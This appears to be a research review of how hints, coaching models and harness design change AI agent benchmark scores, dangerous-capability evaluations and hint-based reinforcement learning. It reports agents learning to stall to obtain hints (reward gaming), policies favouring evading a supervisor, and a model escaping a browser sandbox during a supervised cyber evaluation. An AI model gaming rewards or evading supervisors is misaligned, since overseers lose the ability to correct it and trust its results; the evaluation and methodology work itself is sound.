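HiSentinel and SWE-PRM intervened about equally often, but HiSentinel raised the number of solved tasks by seven while SWE-PRM lowered it by five. Zhao and colleagues judged 106 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions neutral and 27 harmful, but the agent failed only one task with HiSentinel that it had solved alone. They suggest that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, whereas an error that the sentinel misses goes ahead. With versions of the sentinel that raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, the agent solved only 17 or 18 tasks. MiniMax-M2.1's collapse on HotPotQA shows that not every agent can disregard false alarms.

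The test had only fifty tasks, so small changes can noticeably affect the results. In the same paper, the researchers tried a shortcut that reuses earlier computation and should leave the sentinel's decisions unchanged. Tiny numerical differences still changed a few decisions, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, a drop equal to more than half of HiSentinel's gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest agent they tested, improved from 30 solved tasks to 33, which could easily be chance.

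With a publicly released coach from Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder solved one task fewer than it did without a coach, and another agent, Devstral, solved two more. These results suggest that the gains in the original study may not carry over to every agent. They don't refute those gains, because the agents, the step limit and possibly the version of the coach were different.

### When the coach won't let the agent finish

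Explaining a codebase has no clear test of success, as a coding task does, because an explanation can always be more thorough. Zhuo and Liu (2026) studied a coach for this kind of work in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*. Their agent, Ada, explores a codebase without editing it and writes conclusions on topics such as its architecture or how one feature works. They ran Ada with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on four kinds of task in six codebases, and compared the 24 coached runs with runs on the same tasks without the coach.

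After each turn, a model summarises what Ada tried and found. A panel of model judges reviews the run. Two judges follow Ada's overall progress and reasoning, and others join in when, for example, Ada navigates the code or proposes a conclusion. The coach reads their reports and chooses one of three responses. "Pass" leaves the run alone, "hint" adds advice to the tool's output, and "reject" sends back an attempt to finish and keeps the run going. The coach's instructions tell it to leave the agent alone by default.

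Coached runs took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files as bare runs, but their conclusions had weaker support. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well the evidence Ada had seen supported a conclusion, bare runs mostly scored between about 0.85 and 0.95, while coached runs had a median of about 0.68 and a wider spread. Relevance to the task also varied more in coached runs, with more very low scores.

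Coached runs began much like uncoached ones, but later Ada read less code and spent many turns proposing conclusions, having them rejected and trying again. On TensorZero, one of the larger codebases, some runs reached the 100-turn limit.

The most likely explanation is that the coach rejected conclusions that were already good enough. In support of this, the quality of Ada's conclusions hardly changed in a different condition, where Zhuo and Liu gave it a budget of about 12 turns and reminded it as the budget ran down. The judges also worked largely from summaries, so they could have missed evidence that Ada had read in full. The length of the runs may also have contributed. When the context filled up, the software could drop older parts of the run, which Zhuo and Liu warn can make the agent drift from its goal.

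The study included only 24 coached runs on one model, and no runs with hints alone or rejections alone, so it can't separate these causes. The conclusions were also graded by models, using a vote among three that didn't serve as the coach. Zhuo and Liu report that the grades broadly agreed with a sample of human ratings, but they acknowledge that models trained on similar data may share biases. The increase in turns doesn't depend on those grades, so the evidence for wasted effort is stronger than the evidence for worse conclusions.

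### Wink in everyday use

The Wink study has far more data but a less direct measure of success. At fixed intervals, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's reasoning, actions and results. It checks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly. Nanda and colleagues found at least one of these problems in about 29% of 42,920 earlier sessions. When Wink detects a problem, it adds instructions to the agent's context, hidden from the user. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reviewing the code by hand. Wink added an instruction to use the tool, and the agent then used it.

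The study's best-known figures are its recovery rates, which were 90.9% for the 5,194 sessions with a single intervention and 79.1% for the 5,360 sessions with several. A model judge counted a recovery if the problem did not return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. These rates have no comparison group, and an agent may escape a loop on its own. Nanda and colleagues report that some agents had already recovered by the time a delayed hint arrived. Unlike the repair rate, the recovery rate doesn't require the agent to complete the task.

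Two controlled comparisons give better estimates of Wink's effect, and both estimates are smaller. In the first, Wink checked some sessions without sending hints. It found problems in 18.6% of those checks, compared with 15.1% of checks in sessions where it sent hints. The statistical test treats every check as independent, although several came from the same session, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

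The second was a 15-day trial that split all traffic evenly between sessions with and without Wink. Wink reduced the share of tool calls that failed from 5.29% to 5.07%. It also reduced the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per session by 5.3%, and the number of times an engineer had to step in by 4.2%. Those averages include the many sessions in which Wink never intervened, so its effect on the sessions where it did may have been larger.

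The researchers don't report whether the agents wrote better code in either comparison, or how often Wink disrupted a session that was going well. They wanted their problem detectors to be right at least 80% of the time, which allows up to one false alarm in five. They also found that a justified correction could make the agent stop and ask for input, which adds work for the user. In the unrecovered sessions they examined by hand, the most common reason for the failure was that the agent ignored the advice (37%).

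The tests support coaching when an agent fails often and the coach can identify a specific error in time for the agent to correct it. They give little support for coaching an agent that already succeeds on most tasks, or for letting a coach reject finished work without a reliable way to check whether it is good enough. A coach that helped an older model may make a newer one perform worse, because a better agent has fewer failures to fix and the coach has more chances to disrupt work that would have succeeded.

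### How a coach does part of the task

A coach can contribute without writing any code, because finding an error is often harder than correcting it. In one of HiSentinel's runs, Qwen3-Coder had to stop a documentation tool from warning about certain missing pages. Its first proposed edit added a branch that did nothing, so the program would still have printed the warning. HiSentinel detected the error, blocked the edit and prompted Qwen3-Coder for a more focused correction. The agent then read the surrounding code, moved the check to the right place and passed all the tests.

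The division of labour is even clearer on Ask or Assume, a benchmark that removes important details from coding tasks to test whether an agent asks for them. HiSentinel raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate there from 23% to 33%. It can pause the run and ask a simulated user for the missing details. The agents could also ask this user without HiSentinel, but rarely did. When HiSentinel decides that a question is necessary, the coached score no longer shows whether Qwen3-Coder would have noticed that anything was missing.

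A coach may also give away an answer even when its instructions forbid it. Hou and colleagues asked an untrained model to write hints for 1,145 image questions without revealing the answers. In 72 cases (6.3%), the hint clearly leaned towards one option. That option was the hint writer's own guess, so these hints could also push a model towards a wrong answer.

The figure comes from single questions and may not apply to agents, but a coach has many more chances to make this mistake during an episode. If each hint had an independent 6.3% chance of leaning towards an answer, a run with ten hints would have about a 48% chance of containing at least one such hint.

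After training their hint writer, Hou and colleagues checked whether its hints helped because they gave away answers. They read 100 of the hints and found none that revealed the answer. When models had the question, the options and the hint but not the image, their accuracy was 24 to 44 points lower than with the image, so the hints were of little use to a model that couldn't see the image. On questions that the hint writer answered wrongly, the models it advised chose its wrong answer no more often than they did without a hint. These results suggest that the trained writer mostly told the models where to look in the image.

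Similar evidence is harder to get for a coding agent, because no clear line separates advice from part of the solution. A hint such as "The cause is probably in the code that calls this function" contains no code, but it may settle the hardest question in the task. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately moved high-level planning from the agent to the coach, so the coach deserves part of the credit for any success in their coached runs. How much it deserves probably varies with the coach. A 4-billion-parameter coach is unlikely to solve many of these tasks alone, so the gains from its coaching depend heavily on what the agent can do with good advice. But Opus 4.6 is much stronger than the agent it coached. Qwen3-32B's coached score of 26.8% measures what the two models can do together, so 8.8% is still the fairest estimate of what Qwen3-32B can do alone.

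## What does a score earned with hints measure?

A score earned with hints measures how well a model does in one particular harness, including how readily it follows that harness's messages. This differs from how well the model does without hints and from the best it could do with good help. People quote any of these figures as "the" score of a model, and much of the argument over hints is about which one a test should report.

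### Bare, stated and elicited success

*S*(*m*, *h*) is the success rate of model *m* in harness *h* on a fixed set of tasks. Bare success is *S*(*m*, *h*₀), where *h*₀ is the harness with its hints switched off. Success with a stated harness is *S*(*m*, *h*) for the harness the tester names, including any hints. Elicited success is the highest *S*(*m*, *h*) across all harnesses and hints that count as reasonable help. "Elicitation" is evaluators' term for drawing out what a model can do.

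The harness affects all three figures. Even *h*₀ supplies a prompt, tools and a memory, so a bare run still depends on the harness, though it has no hints. Elicited success is the hardest to measure, because nobody can try every form of help, and the best result so far may fall well short of the true maximum. The best of several noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Suppose ten harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and each measured score has a standard error of about five points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 58%. Scoring the winning harness on fresh runs would correct this.

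### Why the hint effect is not a constant

For model *m*, the hint effect is

Δ(*m*) = *S*(*m*, *h*₁) − *S*(*m*, *h*₀)

where *h*₁ is the same harness with hints on. If Δ were the same for every model, hints would leave the ranking intact, and anyone could recover the bare scores by subtraction. An invented example shows how this fails.

Model A solves 40% of the tasks in bare runs, and model B solves 45%. Half of each model's failures are early stops, and the model would solve half of those tasks if it continued. The harness now sends a request to continue after every early stop. Model A continues after 90% of these requests, and model B continues after 20%.

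| Share of all tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in bare runs | 40% | 45% |
| Failed through an early stop | 30% | 27.5% |
| Failed, but solvable by continuing | 15% | 13.75% |
| Solved because the model obeyed the request | 13.5% | 2.75% |
| Solved in hinted runs | 53.5% | 47.75% |

B led by five points without the hint, and A leads by almost six with it, although neither model has changed. The order reverses only because A obeys a larger share of the requests. If both models obeyed the same share, B would stay ahead at any level of obedience, and with full obedience B would score 58.75% and A 55%. Subtracting A's gain of 13.5 points from B's hinted score would put B at about 34%, nearly 11 points below its actual score without the hint.

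The effect in this example is the product of four shares: the share of tasks that fail, of failures that are early stops, of requests that the model obeys, and of continued runs that succeed. Each share can differ between models. The effect must shrink as the success rate without a nudge approaches 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, gives the model a full score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, so a nudge could not raise that score.

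How readily a model follows a hint can also depend on how the hint is presented. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that four models given wrong hints about the answer to a question adopted the wrong answer on 24.2% of questions when the hint came in the user's turn, and on 14.5% when it came in the assistant's. When the wording was the same in both turns, either turn could produce the higher rate, so the phrasing may matter as much as the apparent speaker.

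Real hints can also spoil a run that was going well, which the example assumes never happens, and an average can hide this. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), eight models judged claims by looking for evidence online, with or without a prompt that told them where to look. The prompt raised their accuracy by 11.4 points on shopping tasks and 7.9 on Reddit tasks. On Wikipedia tasks the average change was zero, but five of the eight models got worse, including Qwen-3 32B by 13.0 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10.9. With the prompt, the models found the decisive evidence slightly more often but then reasoned badly about it.

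A score earned with hints also depends on the mix of tasks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests computer-use agents whose information changes during the task. A cue during the run raised a DeepSeek model's success rate by 6.7 points overall. The model gained 33.3 points on tasks labelled "retain" and lost 20 points on those labelled "replace", but each type had only 15 tasks, so these changes amount to five tasks gained and three lost. For a Kimi model, the cue lowered success on "retain" tasks and raised it on "replace" tasks, with no overall effect.

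### The Witness puzzles

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of puzzle games, shows the same interaction between model and harness on a larger scale. Agents had to draw a path across a grid under hidden rules that they discovered by trial. The score compares the number of actions an agent took with the number people needed, over the first five levels of each game, and an unsolved level scores zero. The standard harness shows the board as text characters with a legend. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the text version with the raw 64-by-64 grid and changed nothing else in the harness.

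| Model | Board as text | Raw grid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 (Anthropic) | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 24.6 | 8.7 |
| Opus-4.8 (Anthropic) | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 6.4 | 1.0 |

Kimi-K3 and Opus-4.8 swap places in the ranking. The swap is weak evidence on its own, because only about two points separate them and each model's score varied by three or four points between repetitions. The evidence that the models lost different amounts is much stronger. Opus-5 lost 0.3 points and Kimi-K3 lost 15.9, so no single correction could convert one column into the other. The change affects how the agent sees the board, so it is a change to the harness and not a hint.

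Ning and colleagues also tested something closer to a hint, a card in the opening prompt that stated the rules of the game. In this test, which used different games and settings, the card raised Opus-5's score from 59.9 to 97.8 but Qwen3.8-27B's only from 8.0 to 10.1. A control prompt of the same length, with general advice but no rules, accounted for 3.7 points of Opus-5's gain and 1.1 of Qwen's. Opus-5 played well once it knew the rules, so its main difficulty was evidently discovering them. Qwen still failed most levels with the rules in its prompt.

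With the card, the task therefore tests only execution, not discovery. *Memphis* (2026) reports a similar shift in a simulated errand in which an agent has to source parts and get lamps made. Without a hint, the agent Sol averaged 1.0 lamps per trial. It averaged 9.2 when told where to buy parts, who could wire them and which kind of stand worked well. The higher figure fairly measures how well Sol carries out a plan, but most of the original task was finding that plan. Such scores are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for ranking models.

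### The case for each score

Lee and Brumley make the bare run their primary result because some models follow instructions given during a run and others ignore them. They argue that a headline score that included nudges would mix instruction-following into a measure of how well a model exploits bugs. The invented models A and B illustrate this argument with numbers. Models also don't all receive the same nudges, since a model that frequently submits its work never triggers the stuck nudge. In bare runs, every model gets the same messages from the harness.

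But scores from bare runs still depend on instruction-following, because a model that ignores the opening prompt's instruction not to give up will stop early and miss flags.

Zhu and colleagues defend a common harness by comparing it to a wind tunnel. Engineers comparing two wing shapes test both at the same air density, temperature and speed, rather than on different aircraft, and accept that the tunnel isn't real flight. This is a good argument for testing every model in the same harness, but it doesn't rule out a harness that nudges every model by the same rules. The reason for leaving nudges out has to come from Lee and Brumley's point about obedience.

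Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry instead about underestimating a model. One that gives up at turn 90 may look harmless because nobody asked it to continue, but an attacker would. The UK's AISI warns that standard test set-ups, including caps on the number of turns, may now understate the most that models can do in cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the institute tested models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, and newer models gained disproportionately. A safety test with a fixed budget therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones.

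With strong elicitation, it is hard to decide how much help is reasonable. A tester can give enough hints to hand over the solution, and the score then measures little about the model. One way to set a limit is to allow only the help that the attacker in question could give. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes attacks run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge. People intervened only when processes hung. Success under those conditions is evidence about what novices can do, but it would not have been if an expert had offered suggestions.

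A third view takes the model and harness together as the thing to measure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a model sees only what the harness puts in front of it, remembers only what the harness carries forward, and learns of its errors only through feedback that the harness returns. They conclude that reliability over a long task depends on the harness at least as much as on the model. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" holds that, among leading models of similar ability, differences between harnesses often cause as much variation in scores as differences between models, or more. They divide the total variation as follows:

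Var(*S*) = variation between models + variation between harnesses + interaction

The interaction is the part that arises because a harness suits some models better than others. If the hint effect were constant, hints would add nothing to the interaction.

To test the thesis, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the transcript and retried failed tool calls. The full one added self-checks at each step, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

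| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model scores highest in each harness. When Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of harnesses, the order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 runs, so the count overstates the evidence for reversals. They report that harnesses caused 7.8 times as much variation as models. But they chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately different harnesses, which made a high ratio likely, and they don't claim that it holds generally. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are better evidence that the harness matters.

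The paper is less opposed to model-only comparisons than its thesis suggests. It says today's scores are well defined only as measures of the whole agent's performance, but it later accepts that an evaluation comparing models has to isolate the model's contribution. It calls for disclosure and either one fixed harness or a grid like the one above.

Booz Allen, a consulting firm, takes the whole-system view further in an index of how dangerous models are in cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, 67 points behind the leader, Mythos, but rivalled Mythos when run in a harness built for attacks. The firm concluded that the unit of risk is now the system, not the model. This second-hand report covers only one pairing and doesn't rank the other models in that harness, but it still shows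 that a low rank in such an index is poor evidence of safety.

### What developers and evaluators report

Published results already include several of these quantities. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes tests on simulated computer networks under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model got a goal and a login key. In the other, it also got a rough plan for reaching the goal. The plan raises the same problem of interpretation as a mid-episode hint, although the model got it at the start.

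OpenAI's primary measure was the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts without the plan. For context, it also gave the success rate of single attempts with the plan. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the plan's effect, because the first figure covers twelve attempts and the second covers one. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts without a plan has about a 46% chance of at least one success in twelve. If the plan raised its success rate per attempt to 30%, the figure with the plan would be lower, even though each attempt had become six times as likely to succeed.

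The result without a plan indicates whether an attacker with only a goal and some patience could get in, while the result with a plan indicates whether the model could carry out a scheme that a more skilled person devised. The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, solved no scenario alone and solved two with the plan, though only occasionally. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario alone, in two of its 30 attempts, and four with the plan, one of them consistently. OpenAI suggests the larger model probably did worse because it tended to work for a shorter time. The smaller model gained more from help here, but the stronger model gained more in the Witness test, so there is no simple rule for predicting which model will benefit more.

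OpenAI judged that the mini model's results fell short of a significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed substantial help. That inference is sound for attackers who couldn't write the plan themselves, but weaker for those who could.

The same card includes an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks. METR's conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. An outside evaluator has limited time to search for the best form of help, so it has to rely partly on what the developer knows.

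OpenAI had to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without human intervention", a phrase from its definition of Critical cyber risk. Experts supervised the runs for safety and validated the results, but they could not offer knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary practice, in which a researcher points the agent at a promising target and steers it away from dead ends.

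The rule excluded human hints but allowed a lot of other support. Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex tool at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts later found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. That request is a borderline case because it contributed no idea for the exploit but came from people who had checked the first result and found it incomplete.

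The card also gives both plain and elicited scores for biology. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for questions it refused. On some tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. This version did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting how certain coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a protein (0.35 against 0.40). For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher score. Removing an obstacle such as refusals doesn't always raise a score, so it is safer to take the highest score from several conditions than to assume the most elicited condition will score highest.

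ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, publishes two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in a standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It reached 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long transcripts. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other to measure how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Neither harness adds hints, but the gap between the scores suggests that subtracting a fixed amount to correct for hints would be unreliable, because the gap was 36 points at Astra's highest reasoning setting and 81 at its "low" setting.

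### Ranking models, judging risk and choosing a product

For ranking models, bare runs in a common harness are the best starting point, because each model gets the same treatment and the ranking can't depend on how well models obey later messages. Elicited scores are less suitable because they depend on how hard someone has looked for the right help for each model, and a developer will usually look hardest for its own. A harness can also favour some models unintentionally, as PaperBench's iterative agent may have done with prompts that suited OpenAI's models. Whole-system scores rank each model together with the rest of its system, so they mislead only readers who take them for rankings of the models alone.

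A bare ranking still holds only for the harness that produced it. The coding grid of Zhang and colleagues suggests that a lead of two or three points may disappear in another harness, while a lead like Opus-5's on the raw Witness grid is harder to attribute to the harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, which would require more runs but would reveal a lead that depends on the harness.

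In a risk evaluation, a model that completes a dangerous task without hints has shown that it can, so evaluators don't need a hinted run. But they learn little from a failure until they have also tried the help that a plausible attacker would supply. That help includes automatic nudges, even when the concern is an attack without human intervention, because a short script can send them.

Lee and Brumley propose that readers concerned with deployed risk treat the bare run as a floor and the vendor's own tool as the practical ceiling for a public model. They treat the unreleased Mythos Preview's results as a sign of what may come. The vendor's tool alone can understate the ceiling, because adding nudges to Codex let GPT-5.5 escape the sandbox on many more bugs. The whole-system view fits risk better than a bare ranking because attackers choose their own harness. But it covers only the combinations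 that someone has tested, and Booz Allen's experience with Sonnet 5 suggests that an untested one can change the conclusions.

A buyer should care most about how the whole system performs in the harness they will use, and at what cost. In the coding grid, replacing the minimal harness with the full one raised scores more than any change of model within a single harness. Better support doesn't have to cost more. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 to produce, while its 62.7% cost about $26,000.

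The best choice between the invented models A and B also depends on the buyer's harness. B is better if the harness sends no requests to continue, but A is better with the requests in the example. B would be the better choice again if the buyer could reword the request so that B obeyed it more than about 62% of the time. To work this out, the buyer would need each model's scores with and without the requests, and a count of how often each model obeyed.

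## Why might a policy trained with hints come to depend on them?

Hints given during training can change the model itself, not just its score on one test. Lee and Brumley raise this problem because developers increasingly use benchmarks like theirs as a source of rewards. They argue that a nudge comes from the harness and isn't part of the policy, so a policy rewarded for nudged runs will learn to rely on nudges rather than to exploit the bug without them. They also argue that nudges make the reward noisier. They advise training on bare runs and studying the harness's effect separately.

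They compared finished models and didn't train one to check either claim. Nudges helped GPT-5.5 in a test, but that doesn't show what it would have learned from training with them. So the case for dependence, where a trained policy performs worse without the hints it trained with, rests on an argument about how reinforcement learning works.

### What the policy gradient reinforces

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient to work out how to adjust the model's weights after a batch of scored attempts. The direction of the adjustment is

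∇*J* = E[ Σₜ *A* · ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) ]

Here *J* is the average reward, *a*ₜ is the action at turn *t*, and *c*ₜ is the context, everything the model has in view at that turn. π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability of that action in that context. *A* is the advantage, which is how much better the attempt did than average. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the average is taken over a group of attempts at the same task, and every action in an attempt gets the same advantage.

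A hint enters this formula through the context, where it stays for as long as the harness keeps it in the transcript. If the agent then abandons a dead end and succeeds, the update raises the probability of abandoning the dead end when the hint is in the context. If the policy were a table with a separate row for every possible context, the update would change only the rows that contain the hint, and the agent would do no better in the same situation without it. A language model uses the same weights in every context, so a change made in one usually affects similar ones. Training on the turns after a hint can therefore improve bare runs only through this generalisation.

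The contexts before the hint also occur in runs without hints, so whatever the agent learns in those turns applies without the hint. But the advantage assigned to those turns includes the hint's effect. If an agent makes the same useless edit six times, gets a warning and then succeeds, GRPO reinforces every action in the run, including the six edits.

One way to try to avoid the first problem is to delete the hint from the context before computing the update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the hint in the context both when the model makes the attempt and when the algorithm computes the update, so the update applies to the policy that produced the attempt. Any benefit without the hint therefore depends on generalisation.

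### How a stall warning weakens the incentive to avoid stalls

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 80% of the episodes in which it avoids a stall. After a stall, it succeeds 10% of the time without help and 70% of the time with a warning. If it stalls in a share *s* of its episodes, its average reward is

bare: 0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s*

hinted: 0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.7 × *s*

Avoiding a stall raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in runs without hints but only from 70% to 80% in runs with them, so the warning removes six-sevenths of the reward for learning to avoid stalls. The smaller difference also takes about 70 times as many episodes to detect.

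If the agent stalls in 40% of its episodes, it succeeds in 52% of runs without hints and 76% of runs with them. If training without hints reduced stalls to 10% of episodes, success without hints would rise to 73%. If training with hints left stalls at 40%, the agent would still score 76% during training, which looks better than 73%, but it would score only 52% once the hints were removed.

That 24-point gap existed before training, so the hints didn't create the weakness here, but they removed most of the reason to fix it. Training can also widen the gap by giving the agent practice at using the warning. If its success after a warning rises from 70% to 78% and none of the improvement carries over to bare runs, its hinted score rises to about 79% while its bare score stays at 52%.

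If success after a hinted stall rose above 80%, the updates would make stalls more likely. At 85%, each stall would add 0.05 to the average reward. An agent that learned to stall every time would succeed in 85% of hinted runs and 10% of runs without hints. A plain warning is unlikely to have this effect, because the agent wastes turns to get it and learns little that it couldn't have worked out from its transcript. The risk is greater when a stall unlocks part of the solution. FlashAdventure, for example, gives the agent a piece of a walkthrough after a long stretch without progress. Training under that rule could reward the agent for getting stuck.

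The example assumes that bare training works at all. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail about two-thirds of the time, and the agent learns nothing from that group under GRPO because no attempt did better than the average. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred has eight identical results. Bare training therefore isn't always a realistic alternative, which is the main reason for training with hints.

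### Do nudges make the reward noisier?

Lee and Brumley also claim that nudges make the reward depend on the harness and on how the model responds to it, which makes it harder to tell which actions earned the reward. The same program scores bare and nudged runs, so the grader isn't the cause. Fixed rules don't add randomness of their own, because the same transcript always triggers the same message. In the stall example, turning the warnings on lowers the variance of the reward from 0.25 to 0.18, because success becomes more common.

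The main difficulty is assigning credit. In the example without warnings, episodes with a stall score 42 points below average, which gives the algorithm a clear signal that something went wrong. With warnings, they score only 6 points below average. A success may now come from avoiding a stall or from following a warning, and GRPO gives equal credit to every action in the run. The value of an early action also changes during training as the agent gets better at using the warnings, although something similar happens without warnings whenever the agent's later play improves.

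Lee and Brumley support this claim with the finding that nudges had different effects on different models. But a training run updates a single policy, so differences between nine models wouldn't add noise to any one model's training. The claim is stronger if a developer rewords the nudges partway through training or pools episodes from several harnesses, because the reward then changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. It is also stronger if the hints come from a coach model, which may write different advice for the same transcript. Failed connections, which were more common in Gemini's nudged runs, are another possible source of noise. A trainer that gave the affected runs a reward of zero would penalise the policy for faults in the service.

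### Hint reliance and the transfer bound

Xia and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a success depended on a hint. They work with maths questions and add the hint to the end of the question, not partway through an episode. They take a successful hinted attempt τ and calculate how likely the same model would be to write exactly that text with the hint in view and without it. The attempt's hint reliance is

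ρ(τ) = log π(τ | *x* + *h*) − log π(τ | *x*)

where *x* is the question and *h* is the hint. A value of 0 means that the attempt was equally likely either way, and a value of 3 means that the hint made it about 20 times as likely. In their example, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step that the model could have found alone, while a hint that gives the factored expression does the step for it. Successful attempts that build on the second hint are likely to have much higher reliance.

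The reliance of a hint is the average of ρ over the successful hinted attempts. Let *p*ₕ be the success rate with the hint and *p* the rate without it. The probability of any particular successful attempt is the chance of succeeding multiplied by the chance that a success takes that particular form:

π(τ | *x* + *h*) = *p*ₕ × *P*ₕ(τ | success)

π(τ | *x*) = *p* × *P*(τ | success)

Dividing the first line by the second, taking logs and averaging over the successful hinted attempts gives

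reliance = log(*p*ₕ / *p*) + KL

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the mix of successful attempts with the hint differs from the mix without it, and it is never negative. Reliance is therefore at least log(*p*ₕ / *p*), which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *p*ₕ × exp(−reliance)

Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound because it converts the success rate with the hint into a minimum success rate without it. Suppose a model succeeds on a question 50% of the time with a hint and 5% of the time without it, and the KL divergence is 0.70. The log of 0.5 / 0.05 is 2.30, and adding the KL divergence gives a reliance of about 3.0. The bound is 0.5 × exp(−3.0), or about 0.025, which is half the true rate of 0.05. In general, the bound equals *p* × exp(−KL), where *p* is the success rate without the hint. It is exact when the hint makes success more common without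 changing what successful attempts look like, and it gets looser as hinted solutions become less like unaided ones.

The bound describes a policy at one moment, so it doesn't guarantee that training on hinted attempts will raise *p*. It does give a reason to prefer hints with low reliance. If training raised the hinted success rate from 50% to 90% and reliance stayed at 3.0, the minimum for *p* would rise from 2.5% to 4.5%. But reliance can also change during training. When Xia and colleagues trained a model to write hints and rewarded it only for producing a mix of successes and failures, reliance rose steadily. The hints changed along with the model that used them, so the rise can't be attributed to that model alone.

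#### Why the bound is little use for long runs

The same calculation works for a hint that arrives mid-episode. Everything before the hint cancels out because it was equally likely in both cases. Tool outputs also cancel, as long as the hint only adds text and doesn't change how the tools work. Only what the agent writes after the hint remains, but small differences there add up over a long run. If the hint makes each token about 1% more likely, reliance after 10,000 tokens is about 100. The bound then guarantees a bare success rate of at least *p*ₕ × 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small to be useful.

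Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing a hint with words such as "Here is a hint to help you" also raised reliance, because the model wrote phrases like "Given the hint", which it would seldom write otherwise. If one such phrase had a 50% chance of appearing with the hint and a one-in-a-million chance without it, it would add 13 to the reliance without contributing to the solution. High reliance therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

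In practice, Xia and colleagues divide each attempt's reliance by its length in tokens. This stops long attempts from scoring worse merely for being long, but it also removes the bound's guarantee. If the attempts in the earlier example were 600 tokens long, a reliance of 3.0 would become a score of 0.005, and the bound would give a minimum of 49.8%, about ten times the true rate of 5%. The score can still help rank hints, which is how Xia and colleagues use it when they reward the hint writer.

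Dividing by length is riskier for agents. Suppose a coach supplies the one decisive idea in a run of 10,000 tokens. This adds 13 to the reliance, and the rest of the run would have been just as likely without the hint. The score per token is then 0.0013, about a quarter of the score for the maths attempt. The run looks almost independent of the coach, even though its success depended on the coach's idea.

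### Interventions that some algorithms ignore

The stall example assumes that training accounts for the hint's effect on the reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether training accounts for an intervention's effect depends on the algorithm and the kind of intervention. They study agents whose chosen actions a supervisor can replace. One of their concerns is that a policy could learn to rely on a supervisor who is present in training but not in deployment, such as one who keeps a self-driving car on the road.

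Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action at every later step, even when a supervisor would block that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if the supervisor never intervened, provided that every action continues to be tried in every state during training. Evolution strategies instead compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, so they favour the policy that does best with the supervisor in place, even if it does so by evading the supervisor.

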